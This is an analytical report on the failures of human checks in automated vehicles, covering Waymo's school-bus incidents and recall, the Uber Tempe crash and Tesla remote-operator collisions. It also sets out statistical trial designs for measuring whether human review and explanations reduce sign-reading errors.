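The vehicle did not reject the answer, although its own sensors were facing the bus. A month later, Waymo assured Senator Markey that its vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Waymo could argue that the advice was not dangerous because the vehicle would still have braked for a child, but that defence relies on collision avoidance rather than the human check.

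### What the preliminary report leaves open

The NTSB had established that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the vehicle then moved off. It was still investigating the probable cause, and it warns that the preliminary information may change. It had therefore not determined that human error was the cause, although the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* reported the findings under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). "Human error" would also be an incomplete explanation, because preventing another wrong answer requires knowing why the agent gave this one.

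The preliminary report leaves out at least four things that could explain it:

- **The agent's view.** The NTSB does not state whether the agent saw live video or still pictures, from which cameras, or how large the stop arms appeared. The vehicle was facing roughly east about half an hour after sunrise, so low sun may have spoiled the picture, though the NTSB does not mention glare.
- **The time.** The report gives the order of events but no times for the question and the answer. The interval was long enough for a car to pass. Network delay was probably too short to matter.
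- **The workload.** It is unknown how many requests the agent had just handled, or whether Waymo expected an answer within a certain time.
- **The instructions.** It is unknown what training the agent had on school buses, or whether the screen allowed an answer such as "not sure".

The other cars may also have influenced the agent's answer. Four had already driven past the bus by then, and an agent who saw them might have assumed that the bus was not loading. This is speculation, but investigators can test it by checking what was on the agent's screen. Markey's office had criticised Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, but that cannot explain this answer because the agent worked in Michigan.

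The NTSB announced its investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That would put the final report in early 2027.

### A recall for a different fault

Waymo's vehicles had been passing school buses for months before the Austin event, and the company traced many of those cases to its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles, describes how this happened.

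The vehicles have a function that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software version released on 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the vehicles predict what other road users will do. As a result, a vehicle that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

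These vehicles had apparently read the signals correctly, since they slowed or stopped for them, but the software then mistakenly gave another rule priority. If the software had asked an agent to confirm that the signals were on, the vehicle might still have moved after a correct "Yes". A saliency map might have correctly highlighted the lights and the stop arm, but a record of why the vehicle moved, such as "proceeding to avoid blocking the bus", would have been a more useful explanation.

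In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each violation. Where video did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo also had to include views of what the perception and planning software had computed.

The letter also asks what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and when each vehicle requested help, and it requests any video of an agent's involvement. Complete answers would show how many of the violations involved an agent. The NTSB has established an agent's role in the 12 January event, but it gives no such detail about an event two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo attributes the 12 citations listed in its recall report to software. There are therefore no grounds for blaming remote agents for the whole series of violations.

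### How many incidents there were

NHTSA opened its first evaluation on 17 October 2025 because of a single media report from Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a vehicle that stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

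More cases soon emerged in Austin. An NHTSA official cited the school district's first count in an e-mail to Waymo (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and later figures appeared in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) and in Education Week (2026). The published numbers cover different periods and count different things:

| Date | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
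|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 19 | Incidents documented by the Austin district | Topka |
| 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations from 25 September to 14 November that Waymo linked to the recalled software | NHTSA recall report |
| 6 January 2026 | 20 | Incidents known to the Austin district that school year | Campus Safety |
| 23 January 2026 | 23 | Incidents documented by the Austin district | Education Week |

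Waymo installed the corrected software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. CBS News reports that at least four more violations had occurred in Austin by late January. The event on East Oltorf Street was one of the later cases, and correcting the recalled fault would not have prevented an agent from giving a wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's writers read the filing, RQ26006. Their blog post, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted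 Came After the* (2026), reports that the filing is dated 6 November and lists eight citations from the Austin district, but that the total is confidential.

Most of the 23 incidents in Austin seem to have happened before the remedy was complete. NHTSA's total therefore probably includes cases from other places or later months.

Most of the incidents came after the remedy, so the violations did not stop, but they may have become rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose there were 9 incidents in those nine weeks and 14 in the following 35 school weeks. Then 61% of the incidents came after the remedy, although the weekly number fell from 1 to 0.4. The fleet also grew, so the number per mile would have fallen further. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the vehicles met before and after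 it, and its December 2025 letter asked for a count of such encounters.

### Waymo's reply and Koopman's questions

Waymo says none of these events led to a collision. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the vehicles safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that the company is confident they do so better than human drivers. Waymo reported "material improvement" after the software update, and in November 2026 it said it had received no citations since March.

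The engineer Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

The public figures are not enough to settle this. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 encounters a week, the vehicles had at least 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks covered by the 12 citations, or less than one citation per 1,000 encounters. But the encounters come from all over the United States, and some may involve buses whose signals were off, while the citations cover only violations that somebody caught. Koopman points out that Austin recorded so many because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. Peña mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, but calculating their rate would also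 require the number of times they met a stopped bus.

Koopman's questions about the company's response are easier to assess. He asks when a company should stop operating after it learns that its vehicles are breaking a traffic rule. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, and in December 2025 it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Pausing during those hours would have prevented violations whatever their cause, including a wrong answer from an agent, but it would also have interrupted a service that Waymo considers safer than human driving.

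Koopman also asks how outsiders can trust a company that declares a problem fixed. A citation-free period since March would be encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays, and the number of citations depends on how well school districts detect violations. Independent tests around stopped buses, with and without an agent, would be better evidence.

His third question is whether the fault was old or new. If it was new, he argues, earlier miles without such violations were a poor guide to the safety of the changed software. Waymo had already traced the recalled fault to its August release, so that fault was new. Similarly, a good record for human remote assistance may not carry over once the company changes the question it asks assistants, the screen they see or the software that controls when they are asked.

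### The safety driver in Tempe

Unlike in Austin, where the software requested help, the human check in an earlier case depended on a person watching the road without being prompted. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash.

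The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system changed its classification of her several times. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not have avoided her without braking harder than its design allowed. Uber had also designed it not to use emergency braking just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene.

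The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was doing 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 69 m to stop, and the car was roughly 110 m away when it first detected the woman. An attentive operator might still have crashed, as some drivers in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues did while watching the road.

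The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that usually works. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, which left one bored operator as almost the only protection against a perception error.

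The Tempe crash is mainly evidence about supervision. Uber met the formal need for a human check by having someone in the driver's seat, but it had done too little to make sure that person was watching. The crash is weak evidence about how current software reads signs, because it involved a pedestrian and an experimental system.

Preventing a similar crash depends on people who can ignore the investigators' recommendations. In its summary of the Tempe investigation, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles, and to check that the assessments include adequate monitoring of the operator. Koopman notes that the NTSB later rated NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

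### Remote drivers in Tesla's crash reports

Tesla's remote operators can drive a car themselves, so their mistakes can directly affect how it moves. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three collisions that Tesla reported to NHTSA.

The most recent happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. While the remote operator was recovering it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

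The other two happened in Austin, both after a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. In July 2025, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries, according to the press report *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. In January 2026, the operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. All three speeds were within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, which probably kept the consequences small.

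In all three collisions, the car had stopped or needed directions, and it crashed after the operator began to drive. None resulted from a misread sign, but they show that a person who takes over from a stuck vehicle can introduce a new danger, much as a reviewer can overrule a correct sign reading.

The three kinds of human check failed at different points:

| Event | The person's task | What went wrong | Harm |
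|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Watch the road and intervene | The operator was looking at her phone | A pedestrian died |
| Austin, January 2026 (Waymo) | Answer a question about a bus | The agent gave a wrong answer | None |
| Houston, May 2026 (Tesla) | Drive a stuck car out of a dead end | The operator hit a hidden stump | Minor damage |

A remedy for one of these failures would do little for the others. A camera that detects a distracted driver might have helped in Tempe, but perhaps not in Michigan, where the agent may have been paying full attention. A clearer question might have helped that agent, but not the operator who could not see a stump in the grass.

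### Why successful checks leave few records

Agencies open investigations because something has gone wrong, so their files contain many more failed checks than successful ones. If the agent in Michigan had answered "Yes", the Waymo vehicle would have waited until the bus folded in its stop arms. The bus cameras would have recorded no violation by that vehicle, so the district would have had nothing to report. The NTSB would then have had no reason to examine the exchange, which would have been recorded only in Waymo's logs.

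Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene, so the collision rate is unknown. Three collisions would be a rate of 3% if operators had intervened 100 times, but 0.03% if they had intervened 10,000 times.

Even the failures can be hard to find. Tesla classified only the Houston collision as remote operation in the form's data field, so a count based on that field would miss the other two. The operators' role in those two became public when Tesla stopped redacting its written descriptions in May 2026.

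Successful checks are also hard to recognise, because the harm they prevent never happens. A "Yes" on East Oltorf Street would have prevented a violation but not an injury, since nobody was hurt after the "No". To credit an agent with preventing a crash, an investigator would have to work out what the vehicle would otherwise have done and where the children would have been.

In the recall, checks after an incident partly succeeded. Through its own monitoring, Waymo found a vehicle that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025 and then driven on too early, which had not led to a citation. In October, its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events, and the corrected software reached the last affected vehicle on 17 November. People therefore found the fault and removed it from the whole fleet in eight weeks. But police or school authorities issued 12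 citations for the behaviour in that time, and nobody can say whether the correction prevented an injury.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case, East Oltorf Street, is enough to show that an agent can fail to recognise a school bus's signals in daylight and that the vehicle can accept the wrong answer. A manufacturer whose safety case rules out either failure needs to add another safeguard, such as a rule that the vehicle stays put while its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm.

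One case is not enough to tell how often the failure occurs. One wrong answer would be 2% of 50 answers about school buses, but only 0.002% of 50,000. Even if agents had given 1,000 answers and all had been checked, one error would be statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The same wrong answer might never have been discovered on a street without a camera-equipped bus.

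## What studies could show that these measures reduce risk

To show that a safeguard reduces risk, a study has to measure what happens without it. The NTSB does not report what the Waymo vehicle on East Oltorf Street would have done without an answer from the remote agent, so nobody can say whether the agent made matters worse.

### The effect to estimate

The effect of a safeguard is the harm with it minus the harm without it, given the same vehicle, software and roads. If a fleet would injure 8 people over a certain distance with human review and 10 without it, the effect is −2 injuries. Researchers can observe only one outcome for any single journey, so they need two groups of journeys that differ only in the safeguard. The most reliable way to get such groups is to assign the safeguard at random.

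Researchers also have to choose what to compare each safeguard with. A car with no human reviewer could act on its doubtful reading, keep its old speed or slow down until it has more images. Human review might look useful compared with acting on the doubtful reading, but useless if the car would otherwise slow down. Researchers could compare the message "limit 80, accelerating" with a blank screen or with a plain "80". The plain number would be the fair comparison for the Teslas in McAfee's test, because they already displayed it.

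Some drivers assigned to use a display will switch it off. Researchers should still count them in the display group, because the drivers who keep it on may be more careful, and leaving out the others would then make the display look more effective than it is.

### Why crashes alone are a poor outcome

A standard formula gives the amount of driving that each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₀ + *r*₁) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁)²

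Here *r*₀ is the rate of harmful events without the safeguard and *r*₁ the rate with it. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study of a safeguard with no effect would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The formula is common in medicine. For example, *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in rural Ethiopia, used it to plan how many families to follow.

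Suppose, using invented values, that crashes occur once per million miles, that 1% of them involve a misread sign, and that the safeguard prevents half of those. The total crash rate then falls by 0.5%, from 1 to 0.995 per million miles, and the formula gives 626 billion miles for each group. Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, would need about 3,000 years to cover that distance for one group.

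The distance is so long because, over fewer miles, chance variation could obscure the difference between the groups. Over 626 billion miles, one group would have about 626,000 crashes and the other about 623,000. Even then, the gap of roughly 3,100 is only 2.8 times the typical chance variation of about 1,100.

Investigators could shorten the study by establishing the cause of every crash and counting only those that involved a misread sign. If the safeguard halved the rate of these crashes, from 1 to 0.5 per 100 million miles, each group would need to drive 4.7 billion miles, which would still take the same fleet more than 22 years per group. Investigators would also have to judge the cause of each crash without knowing whether the safeguard was in use, because knowing could influence their judgement.

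### The debate about proof by mileage

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, popularized this kind of calculation by estimating how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. The vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. They would need 11 billion miles to show with 80% power that their rate is 20% lower, and 215 billion miles to show that it is 5% lower.

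These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known. They acknowledge that comparing two uncertain rates would take longer. Detecting a 20% difference in fatality rates would require about 32 billion miles in each group, according to the two-group formula.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the report, but there were deaths during those miles. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece in favour of robotaxis, counts two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone inside the Waymo vehicle. If each counts as one failure, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. The article also reports three crashes with a death or serious injury over those 220 million miles. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, as it is compatible with a true rate anywhere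 from 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list on system safety, calls the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Kalra (2016) had made a similar point in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculating that 10,000 vehicles driving around the clock could cover 275 million miles, the shortest distance in her report with Paddock, in six weeks.

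Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, defends the conclusion but considers the reasoning unrealistic. No company puts a car on the road without other evidence that it is safe, so what matters is how much the mileage adds to the confidence which that evidence already justifies. He thinks the mileage often adds little support for a very strong safety claim.

A more important objection for a study of safeguards is that the calculation assumes nothing changes while the miles accumulate. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update could invalidate earlier experience. A larger fleet can cover the miles faster, but it can't make last year's results apply to this year's software. A study of human review should therefore finish before the software changes, which requires measuring an outcome that occurs far more often than a crash.

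### Counting wrong responses to signs

A suitable outcome to measure is a wrong response, in which the vehicle runs a stop sign, adopts a wrong speed limit or brakes for a sign that does not exist. Suppose, again with invented rates, that this happens in 1 in 10,000 sign encounters without the safeguard and 0.5 in 10,000 with it. The same formula gives about 470,000 encounters per group, with 47 wrong responses expected without the safeguard and about 24 with it. If a vehicle meets one relevant sign per mile, a fleet that drives four million miles a week has enough encounters for one group in less than a day.

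Most of the work is then establishing the right answer for each encounter. If the system errs in 0.01% of encounters and 1% of the labels are wrong, there are about 100 false errors for every real one. People would therefore have to recheck the labels, as they would for a test set, and search the recordings for missed signs.

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, meaning that an error at one does not make an error at the next more likely. This is rarely true. A hundred cars that pass the same overexposed sign may all misread it, and one badly trained reviewer may make the same mistake all week.

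If all encounters with a given sign belong to the same group, researchers can account for the correlation between their results by multiplying the sample size by the design effect. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* gives this as 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of encounters per sign and *ρ* is the correlation, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With 100 encounters per sign and an invented correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so each group needs 2.8 million encounters instead of 470,000. With 1,000 per sign, it needs 24 million. Adding signs therefore helps much more than adding passes by the same signs. Researchers can also avoid much of this increase by having vehicles pass each sign both with and without the safeguard, in random order, and comparing the results sign by sign.

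### Replaying recorded signs

In the cheapest study, researchers collect recordings of sign encounters from a fleet and determine the correct reading of each sign. They then show the clips to reviewers or drivers, giving them only as much time as the car had. They randomly assign participants to see either the software's reading alone or the reading with an explanation, such as a saliency map or a sentence. They measure the share of wrong readings that participants correct and the share of correct readings they change to wrong ones.

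Suppose people correct 80% of wrong readings without an explanation and 85% with one. Detecting this difference takes about 900 answers to wrong readings in each group if the answers are independent. If each person gives 30 of these answers, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, each group needs about 2,200 answers from 74 people.

A replay puts nobody at risk on the road. The ethical limits mostly concern privacy, because the clips may show faces and number plates. The main bias is that participants know they are taking a test and have nothing else to watch. The choice of clips can also distort the result. If the researchers use only signs that the software flagged as doubtful, they learn nothing about confident misreadings.

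Researchers can test explanations for engineers in a similar way. They could train classifiers to use known shortcuts, such as recognizing deer warnings by the trees behind them, and ask engineers to repair them. Half the engineers, chosen at random, would have saliency maps, and all would have the same time and other tools. Researchers would then compare the error rates of the two groups' repaired classifiers on roads that none of the engineers had seen. This would show whether the maps help more than covering parts of the image and measuring accuracy.

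### Inserting known answers into reviewers' work

To measure how well reviewers work at the end of a busy shift, a company can insert recorded questions with known answers among the live ones, as suggested earlier for office reviewers. A replay in a quiet room does not show this. Airports use a similar test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pre-recorded pictures of guns, knives or bombs to some of the baggage images that security officers inspect. Many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats.

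The company compares reviewers' answers with the known ones, separately for wrong and right readings. If reviewers make no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, explains the rule of three behind this estimate, which sets the upper 95% limit at 3/*n* when no event occurs in *n* cases. In the earlier referral example with software that misreads one sign in a thousand, the check was worthwhile only if reviewers wrongly changed fewer than 1.4% of the right readings they saw. Reviewers who made no errors on 300 right readings would meet that requirement. With one error, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, which is too high.

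The 1% limit applies to the average of the people tested. If ten reviewers answer 30 questions each without an error, any one of them could still have an error rate of almost 10%. The company also needs to include difficult questions and spread the questions over day and night. Otherwise the test has the weakness the medical guide warns about, which is that people can find no harm simply because they didn't look thoroughly.

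Test questions must never affect how a real vehicle drives or delay a live request. Reviewers should know that the company inserts test questions, but not when. If they fear punishment, they could start answering "not sure" to everything. The results will be biased mainly if reviewers can recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some inserted threats look unrealistic, for instance because of visible image errors. Using unaltered footage of real signs would largely avoid this. The inserted misreadings also make errors less rare, so the safeguard's results may not hold once the insertions stop. The company should therefore keep them as a permanent part of the safeguard.

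### Simulator trials with misread signs

Tests on signs with known answers can show whether an agent reads a sign correctly, but not whether a driver brakes. Researchers can use a driving simulator to study the driver's response. One group sees the usual speed display, and the other also sees the reason for the car's action. After a long stretch of correct driving, the car misreads a 60 sign as an 80 and accelerates towards a bend or a crossing, and the researchers observe what the driver does.

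The outcomes should include the speed at the bend, the time until the person intervenes, any collision, and how often people overrule correct readings.

Each person can provide only one or two useful results, since the first misreading removes the surprise. Suppose 30% of drivers correct the car in time without the explanation and 45% with it. Detecting this difference requires about 160 drivers per group. The driving-simulator experiments by Huang and Pitts, Omeiza and colleagues, and Wang each had 24 to 39 participants in total.

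The researchers must conceal the purpose of the simulator trial and explain it afterwards, and participants must be free to stop, for instance if they feel sick. The main bias is that people may brake later than they would on a road, because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. Weeks of correct readings can also make drivers less vigilant, and even a two-hour session is too short to reproduce this effect.

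### Randomising conditions in supervised fleets

Researchers can test these measures on real roads if a trained safety driver sits in every vehicle. When the software flags a doubtful reading, the vehicle randomly either refers it to a remote reviewer or follows its normal fallback. Because each reading is randomised separately, both groups have the same cars, software, weather and roads. For a display, it makes more sense to randomise whole shifts, because people learn from the messages and carry that knowledge into the following minutes.

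The main outcome is the number of wrong responses per 10,000 sign encounters, including encounters in which the software was confident and did not refer the sign to a person. Researchers should also record what the vehicle would have done if nobody had answered.

Nobody should alter signs or introduce misreadings on public roads. Withholding a reviewer from some vehicles is acceptable only if the safety driver and the fallback protect people well enough without one. The vehicles with a reviewer may not be safer, since a reviewer can also change correct readings to wrong ones. Before the trial, the researchers should decide how many dangerous events would make them stop it.

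The main bias comes from the safety driver, who prevents some of the harm the study is meant to measure. If the driver brakes before a stop sign, nobody can observe whether the remote reviewer would have answered in time. Analysts can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not braked, but the estimate depends on the simulated traffic. Safety drivers may also intervene sooner if they know that no reviewer is available, so the vehicle should not display this information.

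### Introducing the measure across depots in random order

A company that already plans to introduce human review everywhere can still test its effect by randomizing the order in which sites adopt it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the measure and end with it. With 12 depots, for example, three could start human review in the second month and three more each month until all 12 have it in the fifth.

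Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, a review of 12 such studies or plans, recommend the stepped wedge design where people expect a measure to do more good than harm, or where an organisation can't introduce it everywhere at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* is stricter, arguing that making some sites wait is unjustifiable if the main purpose is research and there is little doubt that the measure works. It adds that if a staged introduction is unavoidable anyway, randomising the order is a good way to learn from it. Training enough reviewers for every depot takes time, so a staged introduction could often be unavoidable for a company. In a driverless fleet, each waiting depot would also have to be acceptably safe without the measure.

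The main source of bias is change over time. If wrong responses fall after March, the cause could be human review, longer days or a software update. *Five questions* therefore distinguishes comparisons between sites in the same period from comparisons of one site before and after the switch. The first kind preserves the benefit of random order, while the second mixes the effect of the measure with the effects of everything else that changed. A company should give all depots each software update at the same time.

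A trial that introduced new explanations at only some depots would need separate teams of reviewers for the depots with and without them. If reviewers from a shared pool like Waymo's handled both, they could apply what they learned from the explanations to the other depots, which would make the explanations look less effective than they are.

Depots differ in their roads and weather, so a few large ones are a poor basis for a trial. For a simpler design in which each depot stays in one group throughout, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the number of sites per group. With the significance and power used above, the formula is:

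*c* = 1 + 7.84 × [(*r*₀ + *r*₁)/*y* + *k*² × (*r*₀² + *r*₁²)] / (*r*₀ − *r*₁)²

Here *y* is the number of encounters per depot, and *k* describes how much the true rates vary between depots. If the typical variation is 25% of the average (an invented value) and each depot records 50,000 encounters, detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 wrong responses per 10,000 encounters requires 13 depots per group. Even with unlimited encounters per depot, each group would need at least four depots.

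With the same variation between depots, a trial would need about 39,000 depots per group to detect the 0.5% fall in all crashes, however far the vehicles drove. A stepped-wedge trial reduces this problem by partly comparing each depot with itself, but this makes the result more sensitive to changes over time.

Researchers often neglect such calculations. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review, examined 85 reports of stepped-wedge trials. Of these, 71 gave a sample-size calculation, and only 59 allowed for the similarity of people at the same site.

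### Checking that wrong responses predict crashes

All these designs rely on a surrogate measure, an outcome more frequent than crashes that researchers use to estimate crash risk. Counting missed stop signs could mislead them, because most missed stops harm nobody and a safeguard might prevent mainly the harmless ones.

Hard braking is the best-known surrogate for crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after controlling for factors such as road type and ramps.

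However, the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these refer to natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. A company could rank roads by hard braking in either state, but could not use Virginia's coefficient to calculate how many crashes a safeguard prevents in Los Angeles.

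Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid surrogate for crashes. It must have similar causes to crashes, and it must rise and fall with them. Hard braking would fail the first condition for many misread signs, because a car that misreads a 60 sign as an 80 speeds up smoothly, and one that misses a stop sign does not brake. A display that made drivers slower to react might reduce hard braking while increasing crashes.

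Hard braking and crashes are both more common at busy junctions, so a correlation between them across locations does not show that a safeguard that reduces hard braking will also reduce crashes. Researchers would need several trials in which safeguards changed the rate of wrong responses by different amounts, to check whether crashes changed accordingly. They should then test the relationship in a city whose data they had not used.

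The shortage of crashes is a problem here too. At a hypothetical rate of one sign-related crash per 100 million miles, Waymo's entire record would contain about three. Companies would have to pool their data, or researchers would have to use other evidence. One option is extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most severe near misses and extends it to estimate how often a collision would occur. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a critique of current crash prediction, argues that this depends on hard-to-verify assumptions about the curve's shape, and that near misses are reliable for ranking dangers but not for calculating absolute risk. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), which proposes a new surrogate measure of crash risk for cars following one another, adds that the calculation leaves out states that are not yet conflicts. It would therefore omit a car doing 80 past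 an empty school crossing.

Researchers can study crashes in simulation without injuring anyone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. At that rate, researchers could detect a halving of all crashes within about 16,000 miles per group. They could feed such a system wrong sign readings and count how many led to a collision with and without a correction. But software that crashes this often does not represent a commercial robotaxi well, so researchers would have to repeat the test with the robotaxi's own software.

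### Counting the harm that a safeguard causes

A safeguard can reduce wrong responses and still injure more people, because vehicles may stop or brake needlessly while they wait for an answer. In this invented example, a fleet meets a million signs:

| | Without referral | With referral |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | 100 | 50 |
| Injuries from them, at 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Needless stops | 0 | 2,000 |
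| Injuries from them, at 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total injuries | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Referring signs to a person halves the wrong responses but raises injuries by half. Injuries would stay the same if referral caused 1,000 needless stops. A study therefore has to record every stop, hard braking and long wait in the groups with and without referral, including what happened to the traffic behind.

Researchers should also count late answers separately. An answer is late if it arrives after the last moment at which the vehicle could have acted on it safely, which researchers should calculate from the vehicle's speed and distance to the sign. They should not count a late answer as a success, even if it is correct. They also should not drop it as missing data, because answers are most likely to be late when many vehicles need help at once.

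### Testing explanations separately from human review

If a company introduces human review and explanations together, a fall in errors does not show which of them worked. A two-by-two design separates their effects through random assignment to four groups: neither measure, explanations only, human review only, and both. In a supervised fleet, explanations could go to the safety driver in the explanations-only group, and to both the safety driver and the remote reviewer in the group with both measures.

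These invented results, in wrong responses per 10,000 encounters, show why all four groups matter:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Human review | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Review alone reduces errors more than review combined with an explanation. A study that compared only "neither" with "both" would miss this, and researchers might credit the 40% fall in errors to the combination. The explanation prevents a few errors when there is no reviewer but adds some when there is one, perhaps because it leads the reviewer to accept wrong readings, as the sample digits did in the experiment by Kenny and colleagues.

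Detecting such an interaction takes much more data than testing one measure. At these rates, each of the four groups would need about 5.9 million encounters. Researchers should therefore start with a replay study of difficult signs. If errors on those signs are a thousand times as common, 5,000 to 6,000 answers per group would be enough.

Crash records from cars with driver assistance provide a rough example. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for crash studies, cites Cicchino's 2017 comparison of cars with and without two systems. Cars with a collision warning, which relies on the driver to respond, had 27% fewer crashes into the car in front. Cars with low-speed automatic braking had 43% fewer, and cars with a warning combined with automatic braking had 50% fewer. If the two effects had been independent, the combination would have prevented about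 58%. But the cars with both may not have had the same low-speed braking system, and drivers were not randomly assigned to cars, so the shortfall does not prove that one system weakened the other.

### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders could check a trial only if the company released the following data, for each group and software version:

- the miles driven and the number and type of signs encountered, including missed signs
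- how people established the right answer, and how often they disagreed
- the machine's reading and confidence, and whether it referred the sign
- the reviewer's answer, when the request left the vehicle and when the answer arrived
- what explanation appeared and who could see it
- what the vehicle did, and what it would have done without the answer
- all needless stops, interventions, near misses and crashes
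- the method of random assignment and the analysis plan, published before the trial began.

Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that American rules require companies to report crashes but not how far their vehicles drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their frequency. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often.

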